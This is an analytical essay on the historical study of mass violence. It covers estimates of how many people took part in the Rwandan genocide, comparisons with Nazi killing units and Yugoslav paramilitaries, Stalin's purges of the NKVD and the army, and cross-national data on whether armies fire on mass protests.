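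One way to estimate the number of perpetrators is to divide the number of victims by the number each perpetrator killed. Straus points out that the result depends almost entirely on the ratio one assumes. Two or three attackers for each victim gives two to three million perpetrators, roughly the whole adult Hutu population, while ten victims for each killer gives 50,000.

He worked from the size of the attacking groups instead. He defined a perpetrator as anyone who joined an attack meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian, even if others struck the blows. He did not count men who only looted, or who went on night patrol without attacking anybody.

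Straus asked the prisoners he interviewed how many people had been in their attack and how many administrative cells those people had come from. For example, fifty attackers from two cells would be 25 per cell. Answers from the 166 men who could answer both questions gave a weighted average of 22 per cell. They had less reason to lie about this than about their motives, since he didn't ask them to name anyone. He estimated that genocide had taken place in 5,852 cells, which at 22 attackers per cell gives a total of 128,744 people.

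He then raised the average to between 30 and 35 per cell, because groups changed their membership from day to day. He added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen to the total and subtracted a few thousand people for eleven communes where few Tutsi lived or where the RPF soon took over. The result was 178,300 to 207,560, which he rounded to between 175,000 and 210,000. That is 14 to 17 percent of Hutu men aged 18 to 54.

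The change from 22 to between 30 and 35 is the weakest step. It adds between 47,000 and 76,000 people, and Straus says he knows of no systematic way to calculate it. His average also conceals large regional differences, from 10 attackers per cell in Gikongoro to 38 in Butare, where the prefect had at first held the killing back. (He interviewed few men from each prefecture, so some of this may be chance.)

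Straus checked his result against the number of people in prison. Rwanda held about 110,000 genocide suspects and its courts were acquitting 19 percent, which suggests that about 89,000 of the prisoners were guilty. He assumed that a similar number of perpetrators were dead, abroad or still free, which gives a total close to his result. But this assumption is another guess, so the agreement supports his result only weakly.

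### Why other estimates are higher

Rwanda later tried most suspects in gacaca courts, community courts that the government set up for the purpose. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023) matches the records of about 1.6 million trials to count each person only once. It estimates that the courts found between 229,069 and 234,155 people guilty of a violent offence, and another 618,000 to 654,000 guilty only of property crimes. Straus would have excluded most of this second group.

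The court figures have different weaknesses from his estimate, which relied on what 166 prisoners remembered about the size of a crowd. Courts convicted some innocent people and never reached some of the guilty. The two methods are very different but give fairly similar totals, which is the best reason to think that somewhat more than 200,000 people took part in violent attacks.

The higher figure of about 510,000 comes from *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott 2014). It is the sum of 432,000 people whom prosecutors accused of individual violence and 77,000 whom they accused of organised violence, mainly with militias, so it includes people whom the courts acquitted. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues describe the figure as a number of participations, which suggests that Yanagizawa-Drott counted some people more than once. He was studying how radio propaganda affected different villages,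 and a total that is too high everywhere matters less for that purpose.

Omar McDoom's figures are harder to reconcile. The 200,000 that Science News attributes to him, about a fifth of Hutu men, covers men who killed or seriously injured at least one person. McDoom (2013), *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?*, also gives one in five, but for men who committed any act of violence. The publisher's summary of McDoom (2020), *Why Some Killed and Others Did Not*, a chapter of his book on the genocide, repeats that proportion. Two other sources on the book give one in four adult Hutu men. LSE's *Social networks and close quarters*, based on an interview with McDoom, includes those who organised violence, while E-International Relations' review, *The Path to Genocide in Rwanda*, gives the figure for direct participation.

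Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues cite McDoom's book for a total of 423,000, which they say he took from less complete gacaca data. That would be about a third of the 1.26 million Hutu men aged 18 to 54 whom Straus counted. For 423,000 to be a quarter, the group would have to be considerably larger, so McDoom probably included younger and older men. His total probably also includes organisers and people who committed less serious violence, which would explain most of the difference from 200,000.

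### The people who did most of the killing

Not everyone who joined an attack killed someone. Straus worked out an example using the prisoners' admitted average of 0.7 killings each. If there were 200,000 perpetrators, and 180,000 of them were ordinary civilians who killed at that rate, those civilians would have killed 126,000 people, or about a quarter of 500,000 victims. The other 20,000 perpetrators, who were soldiers, militiamen and unusually zealous civilians, would have killed the rest, or nearly 19 people each.

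Straus says the exact numbers are probably wrong, and they depend heavily on what the prisoners admitted. If the ordinary civilians killed twice as many people as they admitted, they were responsible for half the deaths. But some of the largest massacres fit his account. Near Murambi, officials lured Tutsi to a school, where militias with machine guns and explosives killed more than 40,000 people in three days, according to Science News.

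Violence appears less concentrated in the gacaca records, where 11 percent of violent offenders were responsible for a quarter of the violent crimes. This doesn't contradict Straus, because a court could record one crime for a man who threw grenades into a crowded church, and many of the worst killers never came before a court.

In *The Banality of "Ethnic War"* (2000), the American political scientist John Mueller estimated that Rwanda had about 50,000 hard-core killers. He pointed out that if each of them killed one person a week for a hundred days, more than 700,000 people would have died. The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that 50,000 killers would have been enough. Mueller based his estimate on the rough size of the army, the militias and the prison population, not on a count of killers.

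### Killing with far fewer people

German killing units had many more victims for each perpetrator. Reserve Police Battalion 101 had about 166 victims per policeman, counting the people it sent to Treblinka. The Einsatzgruppen, mobile SS units that followed the German army into the Soviet Union in June 1941, began with about 3,000 men, including drivers and clerks. By the end of the year they had reported killing close to half a million people. But police battalions, soldiers and local auxiliaries also rounded up victims and often did the shooting, so the true number of perpetrators was much larger.

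The death camps needed the smallest staff. The SS built Bełżec, Sobibór and Treblinka for Operation Reinhard, its plan to murder the Jews of occupied Poland. Each camp had roughly 20 to 35 Germans and 90 to 130 auxiliary guards at any one time. In January 1943 Hermann Höfle, an officer on Globocnik's staff, reported by telegram that about 1.25 million people had arrived at the three camps by the end of 1942. The guards killed nearly all of them, most within hours.

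For Rwanda, the table uses McDoom's (2019) estimate that between 491,000 and 522,000 Tutsi died. Rwanda's government says the genocide killed more than a million people, a figure that would roughly double the Rwandan ratios.

| Whom the count includes | Perpetrators | Victims | Victims per perpetrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda: people who joined attacks (Straus) | 175,000–210,000 | 491,000–522,000 | 2.3–3.0 |
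| Rwanda: people convicted of violence (Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues) | 229,000–234,000 | 491,000–522,000 | 2.1–2.3 |
| Rwanda: participants in McDoom's 2021 book | 423,000 | 491,000–522,000 | 1.2 |
| Rwanda: prosecutions for violence (Yanagizawa-Drott) | 509,000 | 491,000–522,000 | 1.0 |
| Rwanda: supposed hard core (Mueller) | 50,000 | 491,000–522,000 | 10 |
| Battalion 101 | about 500 | 83,000 | 166 |
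| Einsatzgruppen to the end of 1941 | about 3,000 | close to 500,000 | about 160 |
| Operation Reinhard camps to the end of 1942 | 330–500 | about 1.25 million | 2,500–3,800 |

The rows define perpetrators differently, so the ratios in the last column don't show how few people a genocide needs. Straus's count includes villagers who stood at the back of a group and shouted. The count for the camps leaves out the policemen who emptied the ghettos, the railwaymen who ran the trains and the officials who planned the deportations. It also leaves out the Jewish prisoners whom the SS forced to dispose of the bodies. If both counts used the same definition, the gap would be much narrower.

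Some of the gap would remain, because a man with a machete has to catch each victim, while the camp guards received people whom other men had already caught and disarmed. Guns, gas and railways reduced the number of people who had to kill with their own hands, who are the people most likely to refuse.

### Mueller's armed bands

In Croatia and Bosnia, small groups of men drove whole communities from their homes. Mueller argues that such bands, which politicians recruited and loosely directed, carried out most of what people call ethnic war, and that neighbours in general had not turned on each other. In the Bosnian town of Višegrad, a local man, Milan Lukić, and about fifteen well-armed companions forced out 14,500 Muslims. Five or six men reportedly controlled the town of Teslić. The best-known Serbian paramilitary leader, a bank robber called Arkan, had a core of 200 fighters and perhaps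 500 to 1,000 in all.

Politicians turned to such men because many ordinary Serbs wouldn't fight. Only half of Serbia's reservists obeyed orders to report for duty, and in Belgrade only 15 percent did. At least 150,000 young men left the country or went into hiding. The authorities responded by releasing thousands of prisoners to fight, offering them shorter sentences and the chance to loot. The Serbian journalist Miloš Vasić estimated that the independent paramilitary groups were about 80 percent common criminals and 20 percent fanatical nationalists.

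Mass refusal made the war harder for the Serbian leadership to fight. A general admitted that desertion and the failure of the call-up had forced the army to change its plans. The paramilitaries who replaced the missing conscripts were poor soldiers and often drunk, and officers rarely dared to discipline them. In a memo, the army complained that they were more interested in robbing people than in fighting. But these failings mattered much less when the job was to terrorise unarmed villagers, and the conscripts' refusal may even have made the war crueller for civilians.

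Mueller's smallest numbers need careful interpretation. Lukić's band emptied Višegrad mainly by frightening people into leaving, which takes fewer men than killing them all. The bands also depended on the Yugoslav army for weapons and a general framework of order, and Milošević's secret police coordinated many of them. UN investigators counted at least 83 paramilitary groups in the two countries, with 36,000 to 66,000 members in total. Mueller treats the massacre of thousands of Muslim men at Srebrenica in 1995 as a partial exception, because the regular army appears to have carried it out.

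Simons and Mueller (2001), in *Book Review of Correspondence*, debated a more basic objection. Mueller thought such violence could happen almost anywhere, but Anna Simons pointed out that it had happened repeatedly in both Rwanda and Yugoslavia. She argued that because he neglected this history, he couldn't explain why the thugs he described attacked some of their fellow citizens and not others. This is a good objection to his account of the causes, but it hardly affects his evidence about numbers, because a band of fifteen is small whether or not its members hate their victims.

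The later counts from Rwanda fit his view less well. He thought that the vast majority of Hutu had stood by, often with indifference, and that even an estimate of 200,000 participants was probably too high. The gacaca courts convicted more than 200,000 people of violence and well over 800,000 of some offence. Most Hutu didn't kill anyone, but a great many did more than stand by.

### Replacing the men who refuse

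If a ruler needs N willing people and a fraction q of those he asks refuse, he has to ask N/(1 − q) people. To find 500 when 20 percent refuse, he must ask 625. At most about 20 percent refused at Józefów, so refusal on that scale would require a commander to ask no more than about 125 extra people. If half refuse, the ruler must ask 1,000 people, and if nine in ten refuse, he must ask 5,000, which is still far fewer than the number of men in most countries.

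The same formula gives the rate of refusal that a ruler can tolerate. With M people available, he runs short only if q is higher than 1 − N/M. In Rwanda about 1.26 million Hutu men were between 18 and 54. If the genocide needed 200,000 of them, 84 percent could have refused without stopping it, or 96 percent if Mueller's 50,000 would have been enough.

Refusal is much more powerful when a ruler needs a large share of the people available to him. A ruler who has 10,000 soldiers near the capital and needs 8,000 of them to clear the streets will fail if more than 20 percent refuse, unless he can bring in more troops in time. At Belgrade's rate of refusal, a government would have had to call up about 667,000 reservists to get 100,000, but a paramilitary leader who wanted 1,000 men would have had to ask only about 6,667, or fewer if he started with convicts and football hooligans.

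The formula assumes that one man's refusal doesn't affect the next man's. Milgram's experiment with defiant companions gives good reason to doubt this. If a ruler asks 500 men and 100 refuse, he can replace them by asking another 125, provided these men refuse at the same rate. If news of the first refusals raises the rate to 60 percent, he needs to ask 250 instead. He can still manage that, but if refusal keeps spreading he may never find enough men. Secrecy and approaching each man separately help limit the spread, as do private excuses like those the German policemen gave.

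Replacements also have to be able to do the work and arrive in time. A ruler can find another man to guard a roadblock within hours, but he can't replace his only trained helicopter crews, or the one regiment stationed near his palace, before a crowd arrives. He can usually delay a massacre in a remote village until a more willing unit is available, so refusal protects villagers less than it protects demonstrators in a capital.

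### The committed core and the reluctant majority

The core of committed perpetrators has no fixed minimum size. A few hundred people were enough to run three death camps once others had delivered the victims, and a dozen or so could terrorise a town whose police wouldn't stop them. In Rwanda, Straus's estimate of 20,000 most active killers would be 1.6 percent of Hutu men aged 18 to 54, and Mueller's estimate of 50,000 would be about 4 percent. These are rough guesses, but even if the true share was twice as large, a government could have found its core in a population where nine in ten men would never have volunteered.

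Reluctant participants make a massacre faster and harder to escape. Neighbours know which houses belong to Tutsi and where a family might hide, while a militia from another district does not. Groups in Straus's survey averaged 116 people, and those who never struck anyone could still surround a field or block a path. People who reported their neighbours or manned roadblocks made it dangerous to flee or to shelter anyone who fled. Without their help, the willing core might have killed just as many at Murambi, where the victims had gathered in one place, but it would surely have missed many of those who scattered into the hills and marshes.

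A committed core also draws other people in. McDoom mapped the homes of all 3,426 residents of one Rwandan community and found that a man was more likely to take part if others in his household or neighbourhood did. He told LSE in an interview that living within 300 metres of a killer made participation more likely. This fits the accounts of men whose relatives and neighbours recruited them in person, though it may partly reflect similar people living near each other.

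Propaganda can enlarge the group too. Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could and couldn't receive RTLM, a radio station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi, and attributed about 51,000 prosecutions, a tenth of the total, to its broadcasts. E-International Relations reports that McDoom is more sceptical about RTLM's influence, because much of the killing was over before the station broadcast its most extreme messages. Even if Yanagizawa-Drott is right, nine-tenths of the participation would have happened without the station.

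Ordinary people who won't kill can therefore reduce the number of deaths by refusing to inform, search or stand guard, though nobody has measured by how much. They have much less power to prevent a massacre altogether, because a ruler can assemble the core of killers without them. A core of a few thousand men is also small enough for him to choose its members individually and pay them well.

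## How rulers secured their enforcers through terror, pay and rival forces

Some rulers chose their enforcers with care, paid them well and still didn't trust them. Stalin had the head of his secret police shot, and about two years later had the man's successor shot too. Such purges are evidence of how dangerous a ruler thought his own men were, but they don't show that the men would have disobeyed him.

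### From Yagoda to Yezhov to Beria

The NKVD was the Soviet interior ministry, which ran the secret police and the labour camps. In September 1936 Stalin telegraphed his colleagues from a holiday resort that the NKVD's head, Genrikh Yagoda, had proved incapable of unmasking Trotsky's supporters. The Hoover Institution's *State Security Chief*, a chapter of Marc Jansen and Nikita Petrov's biography of Yagoda's successor, describes Yagoda's fall. Yagoda hurried to the resort to clear up what he took for a misunderstanding, but the head of Stalin's guards, until then his subordinate, wouldn't let him in. Stalin made him minister of communications, and six months later the NKVD arrested him.

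Yagoda's successor, Nikolai Yezhov, came from the Communist Party's central staff. Many veteran secret policemen welcomed him because they hoped he would end careerism and forged evidence. In March 1937 he told them that Yagoda was a traitor and that the NKVD needed "purging, purging, and again purging". The head of counterespionage helped interrogate Yagoda and was himself under arrest by mid-June. According to its own statistics, the NKVD arrested 2,273 state security officers between October 1936 and August 1938. They included almost all the department heads and regional chiefs.

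The total number of officers purged is less certain. The Hoover Institution's *Enemy of the People* reports that Yezhov, at his trial in 1940, said he had purged 14,000 secret policemen and was guilty of having purged so few. His figure is six times the number of recorded arrests. He may have been including dismissals, or exaggerating to persuade Stalin of his loyalty, so the number of recorded arrests is the safer figure.

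Stalin removed Yezhov much as he had removed Yagoda. In spring 1938 he put Yezhov in charge of water transport as well as the NKVD, which the Hoover Institution's *Decline* interprets as a way to loosen his hold on the police. Yezhov later wrote that he had hardly gone to the NKVD for two months. Stalin then gave him a new deputy, Lavrenty Beria, who took over the NKVD in November.

The Hoover Institution's *Fall* describes how Stalin halted the mass executions that month and blamed the police for their excesses, although he had approved the killing himself. Beria arrested Yezhov's men one after another. Moscow summoned the Leningrad chief, who shot himself at home. The Ukrainian chief, Alexander Uspensky, left a note saying his body would be in the Dnieper and stayed on the run for five months. Yezhov had telephoned both men to hint at what was coming, but he seems to have done little more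 to defend his own organisation.

Beria's men arrested Yezhov in April 1939. In January 1940 Beria sent Stalin a list of 457 people to be tried, 346 of whom he wanted shot. The Politburo approved it the next day without changing a name. The list included Yezhov, members of his family and at least sixty leading NKVD officers.

Stalin moved both NKVD chiefs towards civilian work before he had them arrested, which suggests that he thought them dangerous while they still controlled armed men. Yezhov was similarly careful with Abram Slutsky, the head of foreign intelligence, because he worried that if he arrested Slutsky, officers abroad would refuse to come home, as one had in 1937. According to Yezhov's deputy, Mikhail Frinovsky, NKVD officers invited Slutsky to a meeting in February 1938, put a chloroform mask over his face, injected him with poison and reported a heart attack. Frinovsky said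 this under interrogation, and Russia's foreign intelligence service still maintains that it was a heart attack, but Yezhov's biographers believe him. If they are right, the fear of defections led the NKVD to kill Slutsky secretly, but it did not save him.

### Why officers went on making arrests

While arresting its own officers, the NKVD also carried out the largest killing operation of Stalin's rule. In July 1937 Yezhov issued Order No. 00447 against former kulaks (peasants whom the state had judged too rich and dispossessed), criminals and other "anti-Soviet elements". The order gave each region one quota for executions and another for people to send to the camps. The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov’s initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937* lists execution quotas from 250 for Kyrgyzstan to 47,450 for Russia, plus 10,000 for prisoners already in the camps, for a total of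 75,950.

Quotas made it difficult for secret policemen to shirk. If a policeman reports that there are no spies in his district, his superiors will have trouble finding out whether he is lazy, merciful or right. If they tell him to find 1,000 people to shoot, they can check whether he has obeyed by counting. But he can fill the quota with anybody. Panels of three officials, called troikas, passed the sentences without hearing the accused. An NKVD man from Tyumen recalled presenting 50 or 60 cases to his troika in an hour.

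Regional chiefs could ask Moscow for larger quotas, and the Hoover Institution's *The Great Terror* shows that they kept doing so. Omsk began with a quota of 1,000 executions. By 10 December its troika had condemned 11,050 people to death, and the local chief wrote to ask for approval of the 50 above his latest limit. By November 1938, troikas across the country had sentenced 386,798 people to death under the order, five times the original quota.

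Two accounts of a conference that Yezhov held in July 1937 to settle the first quotas suggest different reasons why the chiefs arrested so many people. Sergei Mironov, the chief in Western Siberia, said that Yezhov threatened the slower men, that the NKVD arrested four to six of them within days, and that the others went home "in a very depressed mood". Uspensky remembered his colleagues trying to outdo each other with gigantic numbers of arrests. Both men gave their accounts under arrest in 1939, and Mironov had an obvious motive to say that he had acted out of fear.

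Yezhov's biographers checked Mironov's story and found that two of the chiefs he named as targets were promoted that autumn, although the NKVD did arrest several others around the time of the conference. Mironov's conduct afterwards doesn't suggest much reluctance, either. Back in Siberia, he told his officers they could arrest 20,000 people in the category marked for execution, where the quota was 10,800, and sort them out later. Still, fear may have produced the competition that Uspensky described, since a chief who had just seen a colleague disappear for arresting too few people had good reason to promise more arrests than other chiefs.

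One chief, Salyn of Omsk, reportedly protested against the quotas at the conference. The story is second-hand and wrongly says that he was arrested on the spot. He was dismissed on 23 July and arrested on 10 August. Two days before his dismissal he had cabled his deputy to prepare the arrest orders, so if he did protest, he was carrying out the policy at the same time. Under his successors, Omsk condemned eleven times its original quota.

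The purges also created opportunities, because every arrest left a vacancy and the investigation staff nearly quadrupled. According to the Hoover Institution biography, the new men received large raises and other privileges. Some officers took pride in the work. One recalled that the mood in Western Siberia "reached ecstasy" when officers there heard that their province ranked second in the country for liquidating enemies. Others seem to have believed the prisoners were guilty. An investigator later explained that he and his colleagues were convinced of a prisoner's guilt before they saw any evidence if Yezhov had ordered the arrest.

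Such belief would also have made it easier to watch colleagues disappear. In the spring of 1937 the victims were Yagoda's people, and a newly promoted officer could tell himself that he was on the other side. By the time Beria purged Yezhov's people, that officer had spent more than a year beating names out of prisoners. He could hardly suggest resistance to a colleague who knew how to use such a remark against him.

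The actions of the head of the Crimean NKVD are harder to explain by fear. Beria ordered an immediate end to the mass operations on 26 November 1938. Two days later the Crimean chief began having 770 people shot, and he took part in killing 553 of them himself. Beria had him arrested for continuing the killings. He may not have understood that the policy had really changed, and perhaps he was afraid of leaving his work unfinished. But a man who kills only because he is frightened would normally leave more of the killing to his subordinates.

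### The purge of the Red Army

Stalin's purge of the army began in earnest in May 1937, when the NKVD arrested Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the deputy defence minister. Interrogators tortured him until he confessed to conspiring with Germany, and investigators under Khrushchev later found bloodstains on his testimony. A military court condemned him and seven generals to death in June. Over the next nine days the NKVD arrested 980 officers and political commissars.

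A September 1938 memorandum by another deputy defence minister reported that the army had dismissed 36,761 officers and commissars in 1937 and 1938, that the NKVD had arrested 10,868, and that courts had condemned 7,211 for counterrevolutionary crimes. The army later took back about 10,000 of those it had dismissed. Official figures published more recently are lower, at about 34,000 dismissals and 7,300 arrests. On either set of figures, most of the dismissed men were never arrested, so the number purged was much larger than the number shot. Losses were much heavier at the top, where three of the five marshals died.

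Military intelligence suffered most visibly. It lost three chiefs in about two months in the summer of 1937, the last arrested within days of his appointment, and had no permanent chief again until September 1939. By one estimate, the purges removed about half its staff between 1937 and 1940. Stalin accepted this damage while he was expecting a war, and he apparently thought disloyal officers would be more dangerous to him in wartime than a shortage of experienced ones.

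It is difficult to say how much Stalin's purge of officers weakened the Red Army in battle. The army lost several times as many men as the Finns after it invaded Finland in November 1939, but it was also expanding so fast that it would have been short of trained officers even without the purge.

### S-21 and the Eastern Zone

The Khmer Rouge turned on its own members even more thoroughly. About 14,000 people entered the S-21 prison, according to Chandler's history of it, and nearly all of them died. Most were the movement's own soldiers and officials or members of their families. S-21 therefore served mainly to control the regime's own people. Prisoners' confessions supplied names for the next arrests, as they did for the NKVD.

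Well over a thousand people worked for the prison, counting those who grew its food, and many became its prisoners. Estimates of how many staff were imprisoned there range from about 150 to more than 500, and the higher figure would be roughly a third of the total. An interrogator risked arrest if he beat a prisoner to death before the confession was finished. The staff kept working until the Vietnamese army reached the city.

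In the Eastern Zone, which borders Vietnam, terror had the opposite effect. Pol Pot's government was losing a border war and blamed the zone's commanders. In May 1978 it sent troops from other parts of the country to arrest and kill them. It then killed civilians from the zone, perhaps 100,000 or more. The zone's leader, So Phim, shot himself. Some of his officers, including Heng Samrin, a division commander, fought back and then escaped to Vietnam. Others, including a young officer named Hun Sen, had already fled there during earlier purges.

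Vietnam organised these men into a political front in December 1978, invaded at the end of the month, and took Phnom Penh within two weeks. Heng Samrin became head of the new government. Vietnam's army did most of the fighting and might well have invaded without the defectors. But they were Cambodians who could govern the country, and they had defected because of Pol Pot's attempts to ensure his forces were loyal.

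### Rival forces

Few rulers can sustain killing their officers at this rate, and there are less damaging ways to guard against them. A common one is to create a second armed force with its own commanders, such as Iran's Revolutionary Guards, so that if one force attempts a coup, the other can fight it. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Rulers usually combine it with other precautions, such as moving senior officers to new posts before they can build a following and discouraging units from training together.

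*Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak 2020) summarises evidence that splitting the security forces into rival units can backfire during an uprising. Dahl found that soldiers were more likely to join the opposition where the ruler had split his forces, because splitting them breeds resentment and makes troops harder to supervise. Lutscher found a U-shaped relationship, with the fewest defections where forces were moderately split.

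Dworschak accepts this for rulers who split their forces because they fear a coup, but argues that it doesn't apply where a government keeps several forces so that each can specialise. India, for example, has separate forces for fighting Pakistan and for fighting insurgents, and little risk of a coup. Soldiers prefer to be on the winning side, so he expects them to stay loyal if they are trained and equipped to handle an uprising.

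His data cover 144 violent and nonviolent campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006, with one observation for each year of a campaign. He scores each country as 2√j + Σs², where j is the number of separate ground forces and s is each force's share of the personnel. A single army scores 3, two equal forces score 3.33, and two forces with 90 and 10 percent of the personnel score 3.65. Unequal forces score higher because a small unit usually can't stop a large army but may well be specialised. Even a small force may be enough to stop a coup, however, if stationed at the palace gates. He then tests whether the effect of the score depends on a country's risk of a coup.

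For an otherwise average country with a very low risk of a coup, raising the splitting score from 3 to 5 cuts the predicted chance of defection in a given year from 76 to 14 percent. Where the risk is very high, more splitting goes with more defection, though the probability that this relationship is positive is only 83 percent in his model.

The direction of the first result is more believable than its size. Defections occurred in only 22 percent of the campaign-years with a record, so 76 percent looks far too high for a country that is safe from coups. For 336 of his 928 observations, Dworschak had to estimate whether defection occurred, and the effect weakens somewhat without India. He also counts only forces that openly joined the opposition, which leaves out armies that brought a ruler down by staying in barracks. If Dworschak is right, though, dividing the forces is safest for rulers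 who face little risk of a coup and so have the least need to do it.

### Pay, shared background and careers

Pay seems to help keep enforcers loyal. In Dworschak's results, countries that spent more on their armed forces had fewer defections, although military spending covers equipment as well as wages. He also compares two Tunisian presidents. Habib Bourguiba funded his army well, and it put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984 even though it resented the work. Ben Ali kept the army small and poorly funded, and it abandoned him in 2011. Funding may explain the difference, but the 2011 uprising was also much more likely to succeed, so better-paid soldiers might have abandoned him too.

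A ruler can also recruit commanders from his own family, sect or region. In Syria, the Assads gave command of the most important units to fellow Alawites, members of a minority who had reason to fear whoever might replace the Assads. Such commanders have an interest in defending the ruler as long as he has some chance of surviving. But he passes over better officers from other groups, who then have a grievance and are still armed.

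Rulers can use career pressure to recruit enforcers at very little expense. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2020), Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel examined the records of 4,287 officers who served in Argentina around the time of its last military dictatorship. The army discharged officers who failed to win promotion. Those with poor records therefore risked losing their jobs, and they were more likely to join the secret police, where unpleasant work could rescue their careers.

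This fits the German policemen who found it easier to refuse because they didn't care about promotion. It also means a ruler doesn't need to look for sadists or believers, since any large army will have disappointed officers. The study can't show what these officers thought about torture, and some may have wanted the work anyway. A secret police force staffed this way will probably be obedient, but it won't contain the army's most capable officers.

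### What rulers got for the terror

The NKVD's record is strong evidence that a ruler can get obedience without winning his enforcers' loyalty. Its officers served Yagoda, then helped Yezhov destroy him, and those who survived helped Beria destroy Yezhov. In two years the NKVD shot nearly 700,000 people. Some officers were believers and others were ambitious, so fear wasn't the only motive, but Stalin evidently didn't need to know which motive each man had.

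It is less clear that the purges show how dangerous the enforcers were. A ruler whose police could easily overthrow him would hardly dare to arrest their chief, and Stalin did so twice. The officers responded with suicide, flight and a few warnings by telephone. Stalin cautiously moved Yagoda and Yezhov to other ministries first, which suggests that he took the danger seriously, but he then destroyed them so easily that he seems to have overestimated it. Perhaps the purges kept the danger small, since no chief lasted long enough to build a following that would fight for him, but we can't tell from the outcome alone.

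The purges that gave Stalin this security also deprived him of experienced intelligence officers just before a world war and drove some of his enforcers to the enemy. Genrikh Lyushkov, the NKVD chief in the Far East, had directed the deportation of more than 170,000 Koreans from the region. He expected to be arrested, so in June 1938 he crossed into Japanese-held Manchuria and told the Japanese what he knew about Soviet forces in the Far East.

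None of this damage protected the people on the NKVD's lists. Because Stalin distrusted his enforcers, he replaced them with men who had even more reason to prove themselves, which they did by making arrests. A ruler's fear of his own men can therefore leave him weaker against foreign enemies but more dangerous to his subjects.

Terror also seems to work better when enforcers have nowhere to flee. Lyushkov was posted near a border, but most Soviet officers were not, and Uspensky lasted only five months in hiding. The officers of Cambodia's Eastern Zone could walk to Vietnam, where a government with a large army was willing to take them back.

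## Cross-national data on armies facing mass protest

Political scientists have collected cases of the "dictator's endgame", an uprising too large for the police to control, because purges can't show whether an army would fire on a crowd. In the best-known collection, the army was about as likely to abandon the dictator as to use force.

### Forty endgames

In *Mass Protests and the Military*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) looked for every dictator's endgame between 1946 and 2014. They started with NAVCO 2.0, a dataset of 250 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1945 to 2006 (*Unpacking nonviolent campaigns*), and extended it to 2014 using other databases, press reports and interviews with experts. They found 79 mainly nonviolent campaigns that sought to remove a regime or its leader.

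To count as an endgame, a campaign needed at least 1,000 participants and had to take place in a dictatorship. It also had to face at least medium-scale repression, because Croissant and colleagues assumed that a dictator tries his police before he calls in the army. They then studied each remaining case and kept the forty in which the protesters had threatened the regime and the police had failed to stop them.

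For each case, the researchers recorded the army leaders' first decision as a loyalty shift, a coup or repression. Repression means organised, large-scale military violence to put down the protests. The table counts the cases in each category.

| Army's first response | Endgames | Leader gone within a year | Transition to democracy within three years | Democracy after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
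| Repression | 19 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 of 5 |

The leader fell in 19 of the 21 endgames in which the army defected (90 percent) and in 12 of the 19 in which it used force (63 percent), a gap of about 27 percentage points. Comparing repression with loyalty shifts alone is fairer, because a successful coup removes the leader by definition, and it reduces the gap to about 24 points. With so few cases, a gap of 27 points or more would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time even if defection made no difference.

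Only the leaders of Albania and Madagascar stayed in power for more than a year after a loyalty shift, and both left after losing elections.

Nonviolent mass protest brought down only 7 percent of the autocratic leaders who lost power between 1950 and 2012, according to one count cited by Croissant and colleagues, while coups by soldiers or other insiders brought down a third. Most autocrats have therefore had more to fear from a coup than from soldiers who refuse to shoot protesters.

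### Whether defection brings a ruler down

These figures don't show that defection caused the rulers to fall, because generals are readier to abandon a ruler who already looks likely to lose power. If armies tend to defect from rulers who would have fallen anyway, the gap between the rates for defection and repression overstates the effect of defection. If the 21 armies that defected had fired instead, and their rulers had fallen at the rate for repression, about 13 of those rulers would still have lost office.

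The cases aren't independent. The armies of East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Romania all abandoned their rulers in the last months of 1989, when the Soviet Union was no longer willing to rescue communist governments. That change could explain both why the armies held back and why the leaders fell.

The way Croissant and colleagues recorded the army's response has the opposite effect, because they counted only its first decision. Their 19 repressions therefore include armies that fired and later mutinied or split. In Venezuela in 1958, mutinies and defections followed the crackdown, and the president fled. Part of Mali's army staged a coup in 1991, and the Libyan and Yemeni armies split in 2011. If we count those four cases as defections, the ruler fell in 23 of 25 defections and 8 of 15 repressions, and the gap between the two rates grows to 39 percentage points. Counting them this way may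 overstate the effect of defection, since soldiers often desert because a ruler is already losing. Still, four of the 12 leaders who fell after repression had lost the obedience of at least part of their armies.

The gap between leaders whose armies repressed protests and those whose armies defected also seems to have widened. When armies repressed, all six leaders fell before 1980, four of seven fell between 1980 and 1999, and only two of six have fallen since 2000, in Libya and Yemen. All six leaders whose armies defected since 2000 fell. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but an army's obedience may protect a ruler better now than the average for the whole period suggests.

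A regime can survive its leader's exit. In Poland in 1970, the army and police shot striking shipyard workers, and Władysław Gomułka's colleagues in the communist leadership then pushed him out. The army's obedience kept the party in power but did not save Gomułka. A general who cares more about the regime than its leader can therefore obey an order to shoot protesters and still accept the leader's removal.

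Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found a similar association when they compared violent and nonviolent campaigns. They found that major defections by security forces make mass uprisings 60 percent more likely to succeed (Grewal 2023, *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*). Expressed the same way, leaders in the 40 endgames were 43 percent more likely to fall if the army defected. The two figures measure different things, since an uprising can succeed without removing the leader within a year. Generals who wait to see who is winning before choosing a side could also inflate both figures.

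Democracy usually followed a loyalty shift, while four of the six coups only installed a new dictator. This is again an association. Neu (2021) points out that some armies are less able to seize power, for instance because the dictator controls the security forces personally. Such an army may shift its loyalty because it can't stage a coup, and it will also find it harder to dominate the next government. Croissant and colleagues found that armies kept significant privileges in about half the democratic transitions that followed a loyalty shift. The armies that didn't had never had much political power.

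### What predicts whether the army fires

Croissant and colleagues also recorded several characteristics of each army, regime and protest movement. The table shows how many armies chose repression when each characteristic was present and when it was absent.

| Characteristic | Armies that chose repression, where present | Armies that chose repression, where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Military regime | 9 of 12 | 10 of 28 |
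| Army recruited through ethnic, religious, regional or family ties | 11 of 17 | 8 of 23 |
| Army had already committed serious abuses | 14 of 25 | 5 of 15 |
| Rival security force watching the army | 12 of 28 | 7 of 12 |
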